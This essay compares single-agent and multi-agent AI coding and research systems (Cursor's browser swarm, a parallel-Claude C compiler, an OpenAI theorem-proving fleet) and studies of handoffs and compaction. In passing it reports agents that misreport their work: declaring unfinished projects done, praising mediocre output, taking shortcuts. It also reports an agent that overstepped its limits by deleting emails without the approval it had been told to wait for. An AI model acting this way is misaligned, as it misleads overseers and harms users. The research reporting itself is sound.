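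A skill and a specialised worker can contain exactly the same instructions, but a worker reads them in a new context, along with whatever the coordinator chose to tell it. An agent that opens a skill reads them in a context that already contains the user's request, the earlier decisions and the failed attempts, so there is no handoff. The drawback is that everything the agent then does with the skill stays in its context.

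Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converted multi-agent systems into single agents with equivalent skills. On reasoning benchmarks, the single agents had similar accuracy and used far fewer tokens and much less time. But Li found that as the skill library grows, the agent's accuracy at picking the right skill stays steady and then drops sharply. Much of the difficulty comes from skills that resemble each other. PaperAgent, in *Can Single-Agent Skill Systems Outperform Multi-Agent Architectures?*, puts the drop between 50 and 100 skills. Agents choose better when they pick a category first and then a skill within it.

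PaperAgent also reports that a scan of public skills found security flaws in more than a quarter of them. These flaws matter more for a single agent, because a bad skill can misuse everything the agent has access to. In a fleet, a worker that handles refunds can have permission only to issue refunds.

### Folding workers back in

By October 2026 Anthropic was advising some customers to remove subagents. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis describes companies where each team had built its own subagent, until the system looked like the company's organisation chart. One company, with a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer-facing agent, struggled to keep their tone consistent, and the extra steps made customers wait. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills often gave better results than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and often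 cost less and responded faster.

KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) summarises the problems Anthropic saw in large organisations. Details get lost at handoffs. Teams build overlapping subagents that nobody clearly owns. Each team adds rules to the shared instructions until they contradict each other, and Anthropic calls the result a "Frankenprompt". Teams also measure how well their own parts work, but nobody measures the overall result.

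One customer found that a single agent was about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. Agents in a customer-service system often work one after another, so they don't save time by running in parallel. A question that goes to a router, then a specialist, then an agent that writes the reply needs at least three model calls in sequence, while a single agent may need only one or two.

The result has little bearing on week-long projects. It comes from one unnamed customer and measures speed, not quality. The old system may also have been unusually bad, since companies are more likely to rebuild systems that disappoint them. Most importantly, Anthropic's advice is mainly about assistants for companies and their customers, where a few seconds' delay matters and there may be nothing to do in parallel. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel tasks, for contexts so full that the agent's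 work measurably suffers, and for agents that struggle with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

### What better models change

Several of the original reasons for splitting work among agents came from the weaknesses of earlier models. When Neubig wrote, Claude could take in 200,000 tokens and Llama 128,000, so a large codebase quickly filled the window. Windows of a million tokens now exist, and compaction has improved. Builders also used to spread tools over several agents, because an agent with more than 15 or 20 tended to pick the wrong one. Now an agent can search for a tool when it needs one. Anthropic found that this can cut token use by up to 85% and that it improves the choice of tool.

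Cognition's engineers have had a similar experience with a product that investigates failures in running software. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that specialist companies used to make up for weak agents with essay-length prompts, custom networks of processing steps and specially trained models. As models improved, some of these additions started to get in the way, and engineers ended up removing them. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson writes that he often thought he needed subagents, then found an alternative that felt more natural. He built support for them anyway, partly out of curiosity, and eventually found a use for it.

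Three reasons for splitting remain, and better models don't remove them.

A single agent does one thing at a time, however good it is. Anthropic says the main benefit of parallel agents in research is thoroughness, not speed, because together they can search more material than fits in one context window. They typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent and can take longer overall.

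Irrelevant text can still harm an agent's work when the context window is large. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that looks up a customer's order history while diagnosing a technical fault. The history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the context, but the agent needs only 50 to 100 of them. A worker agent can read the history and return only what the support agent needs. Willison describes a similar use in programming, where one agent runs a large test suite and reports only the failures.

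A separate agent can test finished work without knowing how it was built, because it needs only the product and the requirements, so little is lost in the handoff. The usual failure is that the checker declares success after one or two tests. Anthropic therefore recommends telling it exactly which tests to run and having it try inputs that ought to fail. Stronger coordinators increasingly judge workers' results well without a separate checker, so even this reason for using a second agent is weaker than it used to be.

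### The case against a single agent

The most common complaint about using a single agent is that it is slow. In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), Patrick McKenzie calls working with one agent "hurry-up-and-wait" because he spent so much time watching it think. He now prefers Grimm, a system that runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents that can message each other. Grimm belongs to a hedge fund that he advises and that owns a large stake in Anthropic. But his complaint is about his own idle time, which he could also fill by giving several agents unrelated projects, so it supports having many agents more than it supports splitting one project among them.

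Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, a reply to Yan from a rival company, compares dismissing fleets with dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison is fair, but it also helps Yan. Extra cores speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* processors can make the whole job faster by at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

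By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of a project is sequential, ten agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast. Yan argues that a larger share of software work is sequential than you would guess from the list of files.

A single agent can also get stuck on a mistaken assumption, because the history that records its reasons for choosing a design also preserves any mistakes in them, and the agent may keep building on those. Rachleff and colleagues write that agents investigating failures used to settle on an answer too early and explore too few alternatives. They say better models have largely overcome this, but Cognition still assigns its code reviews to an agent that hasn't seen the coding agent's reasoning.

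The most damaging objection to this view is that an agent no longer has the whole context once it has compacted its history into a summary. If each compaction has a 97% chance of keeping some important detail, the detail has an 86% chance of surviving five compactions and a 12% chance of surviving 69, which is roughly how many a single agent might have needed for the Bun port. The true figure could be much better, since a decision that mattered enough to survive several summaries will probably survive the next, and the agent can often recover it from the code. But workers who all read the same rulebook are each only one step away from the original decision, however long the project lasts. On a long enough project, the single agent may therefore be relying on information that has been passed along more times than theirs.

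Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) adds that long sessions get slower and more expensive even before the context window is full.

### What each side concedes

People who favour single agents accept using workers to search, check finished work, and handle pieces that don't affect each other. Neubig also makes an exception for agents that hold private information or act for different people, where a shared context would defeat the purpose of separating them. These exceptions cover a lot of work, including most of a migration like Bun's.

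Supporters of parallel agents agree that one agent should handle work whose parts keep changing one another. Willison recommends parallel subagents for editing several files only if the files don't depend on each other. Osmani thinks three focused agents beat one generalist working three times as long, but he also warns that adding agents without a way to coordinate them makes the work harder. Anthropic would have one agent plan, implement and test a feature, and would also keep components that need constant back-and-forth with a single agent. It would let separate agents build a website's visible part and its server at the same time if both agents follow a fixed description of how the two parts communicate.

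The two sides still disagree about new products. Nobody can write that fixed description until someone has made the main design decisions, and those often change once people try the first version. A single agent can revise a decision and keep working with the reasons still in its context. A fleet can do so only if someone notices that the decision has changed, records the change where every worker will see it, and finds the finished pieces that relied on the old decision.

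## The view that a lasting plan can direct short-lived workers

The third view is that a project can keep its goal in something that outlasts any one worker, such as written instructions, a task list, a test suite, or a coordinating agent that leaves the detailed work to others. Supporters agree with Yan that something has to keep track of the whole project, but they don't think it has to be the agent that writes the code.

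In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a large job as a tree, with the goal at the root and small units of work at the leaves. A single agent has to work on every leaf while keeping the goal and the branches above that leaf in its context. Lin thinks this is why long-running agents drift. They either concentrate on the current piece and lose track of the goal, or keep track of the goal and do the piece badly. If some agents only plan and others only implement, no agent has to keep both the overall plan and the details of each piece in its context. He suspects that this smaller load on each agent matters more than working in parallel, so dividing the roles should help even on medium-sized jobs.

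### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor reached this design after several others failed. The project began in November 2025 as Lin's own attempt to have AI build a web browser. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) reports that Lin chose a browser because it is very complex but well specified, and because anyone can see whether a page looks right.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes first having Claude Opus 4.5 write a detailed plan for a browser engine, then repeatedly telling it to "keep going". The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, announced success far too early and got stuck on difficult details. Lin then had the agent map the dependencies between parts of the work, and manually started other agents on those parts. They produced more code, but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't communicate or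 report problems with the project as a whole.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely. With them, the software could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but one agent would have taken far too long to build a complete engine. So Cursor tried a group of agents with equal status and one shared file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock kept two agents from claiming the same task.

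Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, failed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if 30% to 47% of the work had to be done in sequence, and then no number of agents could be more than about 3.4 times as fast as one.

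Cursor replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file freely, and a write failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for a difficult problem or for building a feature from start to finish, and the code kept changing for long periods without progress. At least with the models of late 2025, a fleet needed more than agents that could each complete small tasks.

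### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next design gave the agents different roles. A planner set out what to deliver, an executor was responsible for delivering it and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. Each cycle started fresh so that agents would not carry an overly narrow focus from one cycle to the next.

This solved most of the coordination problems. But each cycle lasted as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made at the start couldn't adapt to what the workers discovered. So Cursor combined the planner and the executor in one agent that ran continuously, and removed the judge. The new executor had to keep rewriting its notes instead of adding to them, summarised its history when its context filled up, and had reminders of its aim in its instructions. It still behaved strangely. It went to sleep at random, stopped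 other agents, did the workers' coding itself, refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

Lin blames the executor's problems on the number of jobs it had, which ranged from research and planning to reviewing and merging code. That is plausible, but the executor was also the longest-running agent Cursor had tried in the role, so the experiment can't separate the effects of having too many jobs from those of running too long.

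In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything in the user's instructions but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which is then fully responsible for that part and can create subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without knowing about the larger system, and ends by writing a single handoff that describes what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the task. The planner that set the task receives the handoff as a new message and can change its plans, even if it had considered its part finished. The agents that Lin started by hand had no such way to report back.

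Lin showed Willison a screen tracking one group of agents that had been working for almost 46 hours on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The group had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished tasks, and had produced about 514 million tokens. That is roughly 26 finished tasks and 57 million tokens per planner. If the handoffs were as long as the summaries Anthropic describes, which are 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, each planner would have received at most about 52,000 tokens of them. Planners also read code, so their contexts held more than this, but the calculation shows how little of the workers' output a planner needs to see.

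Cursor also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. At the swarm's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, the integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit. Cursor now sells a similar arrangement. In *Introducing Projects*, Robbins and Lindh describe it as a coordinator that keeps context over months of work while other agents write the code.

### What the swarm produced

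The agents wrote over a million lines of code for the browser, called FastRender, in close to a week. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own codebase from the Solid web framework to React, making about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. When Cursor announced these results in January 2026, the migration was passing automated tests but still needed careful human review.

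The same announcement included a smaller job, in which what Lin calls "a long-running agent" made video rendering in a Cursor product 25 times faster. Cursor had already merged that code and expected to release it soon, so the result Lin credits to a single agent was the closest of the three to reaching customers.

Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, presents the browser as a sign of AI's growing attention span. She quotes Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer, who thinks the length of task a system can complete coherently is a very good indicator of its intelligence. That may be true of the system, but the swarm's week of work and the 11-day Bun port are poor evidence about any one agent's attention span.

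### The dispute over the browser

Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser didn't compile. The writer, a programmer, had checked the latest 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor also hadn't identified a working version that others could use to check its screenshots.

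Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that he had added a newer version that fixed the build. He said the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did arrive at working code. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. It displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly and mostly correctly, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near a search button.

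The broken commits were partly a result of how Cursor ran the swarm. When it required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error. So Cursor allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady. But if errors arise independently and an average of five are open at any moment, only about 0.7% of commits (*e*⁻⁵) would have no errors, even if agents fixed each one within minutes. A swarm can therefore make steady progress while almost never having a version that compiles. Lin's solution is a separate branch that an agent regularly cleans up for release, and the critics had reason to complain that Cursor hadn't given them one.

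They also disputed that the browser was built "from scratch". It used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, and Taffy, a library that calculates certain page layouts. Lin agreed that agents could have written some of these parts and began removing them. But he denied that agents had only glued existing code together, since they were writing the JavaScript engine, most of the layout code and the system that draws the page, among other parts.

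Some of the borrowing happened because Lin had never specified which outside libraries the agents could use. He told Willison that one agent had added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because others were still writing the project's own and it needed one that worked straight away. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem. Other gaps in the instructions did more damage. Agents told to implement web standards spent their time on obscure features, and the first simple browser had a structure that couldn't grow into a complete one. When the goal is set out in a document that every planner follows, anything missing from it affects the whole project.

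Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company sells software for managing code quality, so it has an interest in finding problems. It also didn't test how well the browser displayed pages. Still, Yan would expect tangled code from workers who can't see each other's decisions. But agents working alone also write tangled code, so the score can't show how much of the problem came from splitting the work.

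The critic embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, with no outside Rust libraries, and that the browser displayed Willison's blog with only one image missing. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines. It was a more ambitious project, and a skilled programmer directed the single agent, while nobody could steer Cursor's swarm once a run had started. Even so, the comparison suggests that line count is a very poor measure of what the swarm achieved.

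By July 2026, Lin himself had written that FastRender "fell far short of polished software" and had redesigned the swarm. He compared the old and new versions on another task, rebuilding the database program SQLite in Rust from its documentation alone. Both versions had the same models and the same time, and Cursor scored them on tests the agents hadn't seen. The new swarm did better with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of the tests within four hours, while the old one got so out of control that Cursor paused it before the second hour. Better coordination helped, but a comparison of two swarms can't show whether one agent would have done as well.

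### A compiler with no coordinator

A fleet can also keep its goal without a planner. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which turns source code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted it to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

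Each agent ran in a version of the Ralph loop. It began every session in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and usually chose the "next most obvious" problem. To claim a task, it put a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing the task, an agent merged its changes with the others' work, removed the file and ended the session.

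Carlini's locks worked much better than Cursor's, probably in part because each lock covered a single task. An agent that held one for hours didn't stop the others from claiming different tasks, whereas Cursor's agents all had to use the same lock. Carlini's compiler agents could also find tasks easily, since every failing test was a task.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. The average session cost about $10, produced about 70,000 tokens, and lasted less than three hours if all 16 agents ran continuously. Anthropic warns that such a fresh start works only if the files contain enough for the next agent to carry on. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files, and when they got stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches.

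Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. They had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. The agents also couldn't judge how much time had passed and might spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which made new failures easy to identify, but samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.

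This arrangement stopped working when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel. With the test suites, they had hundreds of separate problems to work on, but compiling the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler that he could trust to compile correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files. After that, the agents still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. Carlini gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing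 duplicate code or making the compiler faster, but mostly left them to choose their own tasks. With the GCC test, though, he did the hardest part of a coordinator's job, finding a way to divide the work.

The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, though on one of them it needed GCC for an early stage of booting. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Its compiled programs ran slower than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults without fully succeeding. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM and the programming language Swift, was generally impressed by the code.

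### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

Agents working on an open problem in mathematics have only a statement to prove or disprove, without the test suites that guide work on a compiler. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a fleet solved one such problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, even when the outside force acting on it is smooth.

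OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. It asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. A group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them in new prompts for the others. The group that found the proof, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, had received ideas from other groups in this way. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a formal version of the proof.

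The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. The average is rough, because other groups also worked on the problem and the number of agents may have changed. But 13 million tokens would fill a million-token context window 13 times, even without counting what the agents read. The agents must have discarded or summarised most of their history, or other agents must have replaced them.

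OpenAI doesn't say whether the 10,000 agents all worked from start to finish or whether each place was filled by one short-lived agent after another. The figures are compatible with both, since a single agent could produce 13 million tokens in 88 hours by writing about 41 a second, which is a realistic speed. OpenAI does say that it moved its agents to a newer version of the model during the run. An agent that continues with a different model keeps only its stored text, so even an agent that lasted for the whole run may have been the same agent only in a limited sense.

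It is also unclear how much the agents divided the problem. They might have proved separate parts and combined them, or thousands might have searched for the same idea until one found it. Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026) quotes Ethan Knight of OpenAI, who credits "huge amounts of unstructured parallel test-time compute" and says the agents, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, decided for themselves how to work together. Cotra argues that long projects generally divide into short tasks, with the possible exception of a mathematician spending a year on one conjecture. A fleet has now solved a problem of that kind in four days, but if the agents searched widely, the result is weak evidence that the problem could be divided.

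The agents also didn't have to find the whole strategy themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to build a singularity by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the outside force in their construction wasn't smooth. Years of human work had therefore narrowed the problem before the fleet started. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the computing cost at several million dollars. This fits the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison (2026) uses for his own estimate in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. At that price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million.

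### Where the goal was

| Project | Where the goal was written down | Who chose the next task | Did any agent have to keep the goal throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, with a judge and fresh starts | The user's instructions | Planners | No, each cycle could begin again from the instructions and the code |
| Cursor, final design | The user's instructions | A root planner and its subplanners | The root planner, with the help of summaries and notes |
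| C compiler | Carlini's prompt and the tests | Mostly the workers themselves | No |
| Navier–Stokes | The problem statement in the prompts | Agents within a group, and people who moved and re-prompted the groups | Unknown |

Cursor's accounts leave some doubt about which of its two designs it used to write the browser. The January announcement describes a judge and fresh starts, but the longer, later history says the judge was gone by the final version. The browser therefore doesn't show whether a swarm needs a long-lived planner. In January, Lin still considered periodic fresh starts necessary to prevent drift.

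People kept track of the goals for longer than any agent had to. Lin rewrote the browser's instructions between runs as he saw what was wrong with the results. Carlini kept changing the tests for two weeks, and OpenAI's researchers decided which problem should get more agents. In the largest Cursor runs, people also made the first division of the work, splitting the browser into separate areas and giving each its own group of agents. Like the Bun port, these projects support the claim that workers can be short-lived much more strongly than the claim that a goal needs no further attention once it is written down.

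Endurance seems to matter when an agent takes over the planning. Lin found GPT-5.2 much better than other models at long autonomous work because it followed instructions and stayed focused. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 also planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding. Lin told Willison that the instructions went well beyond coding, since agents also had to learn how to work within the harness and without a user's feedback. Lin gives no figures for the model comparison, and a good planner also needs judgment about how to divide work, so endurance may be only part of the explanation.

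Perhaps only a few agents need these abilities. In the SQLite experiment, swarms that used a leading model to plan and a cheaper one to do the work produced results of similar quality to swarms that used one model for everything. The CSS group had only nine planners for 111 tasks in progress.

However, having several planners brings back the problem Yan described with his two workers. Lin calls it "split-brain design", where two planners that don't know about each other build the same concept in different ways. Giving every worker a clear task doesn't prevent this, because the conflict is between the plans. A planner above them could notice that both parts of the project need the same thing, but only from the tasks it set and the handoffs it received.

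## What gets lost when agents hand work to one another

Yan doubts that notes, files and messages can tell an agent everything it needs to know about work it didn't do, but Lin's swarms depend on them. The reliability formula reduced this disagreement to one number, the chance *h* that a handoff passes on everything the next agent needs. But handoffs fail in several ways that need different remedies.

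### Facts that never reach the decision

Sometimes one agent knows the decisive fact, and the others never hear it or don't act on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this in which four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but individual agents also know facts that should settle the choice in favour of the better one.

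Over 400 rounds per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail in the same way. People don't mention what only they know, or they stop pressing the point once everyone else agrees.

The test is designed to cause failures, so its percentages don't indicate how often ordinary projects go wrong. But a worker that finds the only test result contradicting the plan is in much the same position. The result is useful only if the worker reports it and the coordinator takes it seriously.

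### Reasons that the files don't show

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through 75 bug-fixing tasks and had new agents take over. They stopped the first agent after its first edit, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test, which gave 181 stopping points. Every new agent got the same half-finished code. Some got nothing else, while others also got the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for details such as test evidence and remaining doubts.

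| Received with the code | Median actions and results logged, Qwen | Solved, Qwen | Solved, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 46.4% | 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 | 51.4% | 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 | 50.8% | 44.8% |

Notes saved a lot of work but had a smaller effect on whether the agent succeeded. The agents with only the code needed the most work after a failed test, because they could see that a file had changed but not why, or what had failed. A programmer writing on slhck.info has his agents end each session with a list of "undocumented gotchas" because the dead ends they discover rarely make it into the code.

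These success rates make takeovers look easier than they are. At 61 of the stopping points the code was already correct, so the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 where the work was unfinished, agents with only the code solved 14–24% of the tasks, and the best kind of handoff raised this to 24–28%. The models were small, and the tasks would have taken a person at most four hours. The experiment also didn't include an agent that carried on without interruption, so its results don't measure how much the notes failed to convey. The full log was usually the most useful handoff, but the median opening prompt containing it had 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for notes. A full log would quickly become impractical on a project lasting weeks.

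### One stale fact, ten workers

A handoff can also pass on outdated information. Churchill (2026) gives an example in *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet*, which draws on months of running a fleet with a shared memory. A release moves to Friday and then to the following Tuesday. If only one worker is told about the second change, the fleet has two dates and no way to tell which is current. Ten workers that read the old date will make the same mistake on ten branches, and they can't catch it by comparing what they read, because they all read the same date.

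Churchill recommends dating every entry, checking it against the live code before acting on it, regularly deleting outdated entries, and logging what each worker was told. His advice is based on experience, not measurements, but the problem he describes is a real weakness of the rulebooks and task lists that guide short-lived workers.

Researchers have begun to study who should be able to read and write such a memory. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, gave teams of agents sequences of coding, research and database tasks. They describe three arrangements:

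- With local memory, each agent keeps its own store, so the team's knowledge becomes more fragmented as the team grows.
- With shared memory, everyone uses one store, which can fill up with entries that are irrelevant to the task at hand.
- With hybrid memory, agents keep their own task histories but share the procedures they have learned and a record of who is good at what.

One memory system for teams of agents improved results over long sequences of tasks and used fewer tokens than competing systems. Smaller teams sometimes outperformed larger ones when their memory helped them reuse experience. These results are about learning from one task to the next and may not apply to a single long project.

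The system also doesn't fully solve the problem of stale facts. It rates a procedure by the percentage of its uses that succeeded. A procedure that worked 20 times and then failed five times in a row because the code had changed would still be rated 80%.

### Eighty agents build a game

Yan's mismatched bird and background came from two workers who made different assumptions. Anthropic tried something similar with swarms of 10 to 80 agents, giving each swarm 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository.

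Swarms of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both merged most of its work and regularly changed files that other agents had written. Giving the teams fixed roles or appointing one agent as CEO made little difference.

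All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. So the experiment shows which models could combine their changes, but not which could build a good product together. Human teams often give each part of a codebase an owner, so keeping to your own files isn't always a fault. But it can't reveal conflicting assumptions. Git flags a conflict when two agents change the same lines, but not when one agent's combat system measures time in turns and another's map measures it in seconds.

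Copies of one model tend to make the same guesses, which should help but can also cause collisions. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### Work that only looks finished

An agent can also mistakenly hand over incomplete work as finished. Anthropic had a single agent build a program for making retro video games. The program's editor looked plausible, but when an engineer tried to play a game, the characters didn't respond to any keys. The code connecting them to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

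An Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre. In a fleet, a coordinator relies on that praise to decide what to do next. If an agent reports that a broken feature works, the coordinator will assign work that depends on it, and the fault may not surface until other agents have built several pieces that depend on it.

### Compaction is a handoff too

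Even a single long-running agent hands work to itself every time it compacts its history. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it to wait for their approval before acting. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails after compaction and a message such as "continue". In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

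The compaction methods tested preserved only 17% of such instructions on average. When a separate step collected the instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived. The same model wrote the summary in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the separate step.

An agent can lose instructions without a noticeable drop in its score on an ordinary benchmark. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether their context was compacted into a summary at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, though the lower limit led to many more compactions. Their progress was saved on disk, where they could reread it. But the program-building task's three rules against cheating were only in the context. On average,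 about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The experiment covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each, so small differences in performance could have gone unnoticed.

A summary can also contain things that aren't true. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell which entries in its summary are established facts and which are guesses by the model that wrote the summary. In 29 of the 35 failed runs the paper analyses, the action that caused the failure followed directly from an entry in the summary.

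### Summaries of summaries

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based puzzles with hidden rules to measure what happens when agents keep summarising each other's summaries. In one puzzle, an agent has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The rules of each puzzle fit into 300 characters, and an agent that knows them nearly always succeeds.

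In the basic comparison, one agent plays a puzzle eight times, from a different starting position each time, and keeps its whole history. In the other condition, a chain of eight agents play once each, and each leaves the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. For most of them, the eight agents got about as far as the single agent did in four attempts.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 in the last four attempts, on the ten puzzles where the chain lost the most:

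| Who plays, and with what | Score |
|---|---|
| New agents, each with a note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| New agents, each with a note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| New agents, each with the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent with its whole history | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and summarising earlier summaries lowered it by another 1.82. These figures probably exaggerate the loss because they come from the ten worst puzzles. Across all 56 puzzles, the chain scored 0.64 points less than the single agent, and basing the notes on the full record recovered 0.39 points of that.

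Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several attempts. Until then, they exist as scattered observations, and the writer leaves these out because they don't seem to matter. The notes kept a correct fact 89% of the time but added a missing one only 14% of the time. If *p* is the share of facts in the notes, gains and losses balance when

0.14 × (1 − *p*) = 0.11 × *p*

which gives *p* = 56%. In the experiment, the notes levelled off at about 50%. Instructions to write better notes barely helped, but raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score on the ten puzzles from 1.65 to 3.83. Workers in real fleets can write longer reports than that, so they may lose less per handoff.

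These results support half of Yan's argument. The full record is much more useful than a message, but a new agent can use that record as well as the agent that produced it can.

A record doesn't help if nobody reads it, though. Salle and colleagues also saved the full history to a file that the agent could open after compaction, and this didn't improve results. This is probably because Salle's agents had to decide to look, whereas Liu showed the record to whoever was writing the next note. A readable summary may even discourage agents from looking. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that agents reread files less often after a summary than after methods that deleted old output and left a visible gap.

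### Anthropic's harness for a chain of sessions

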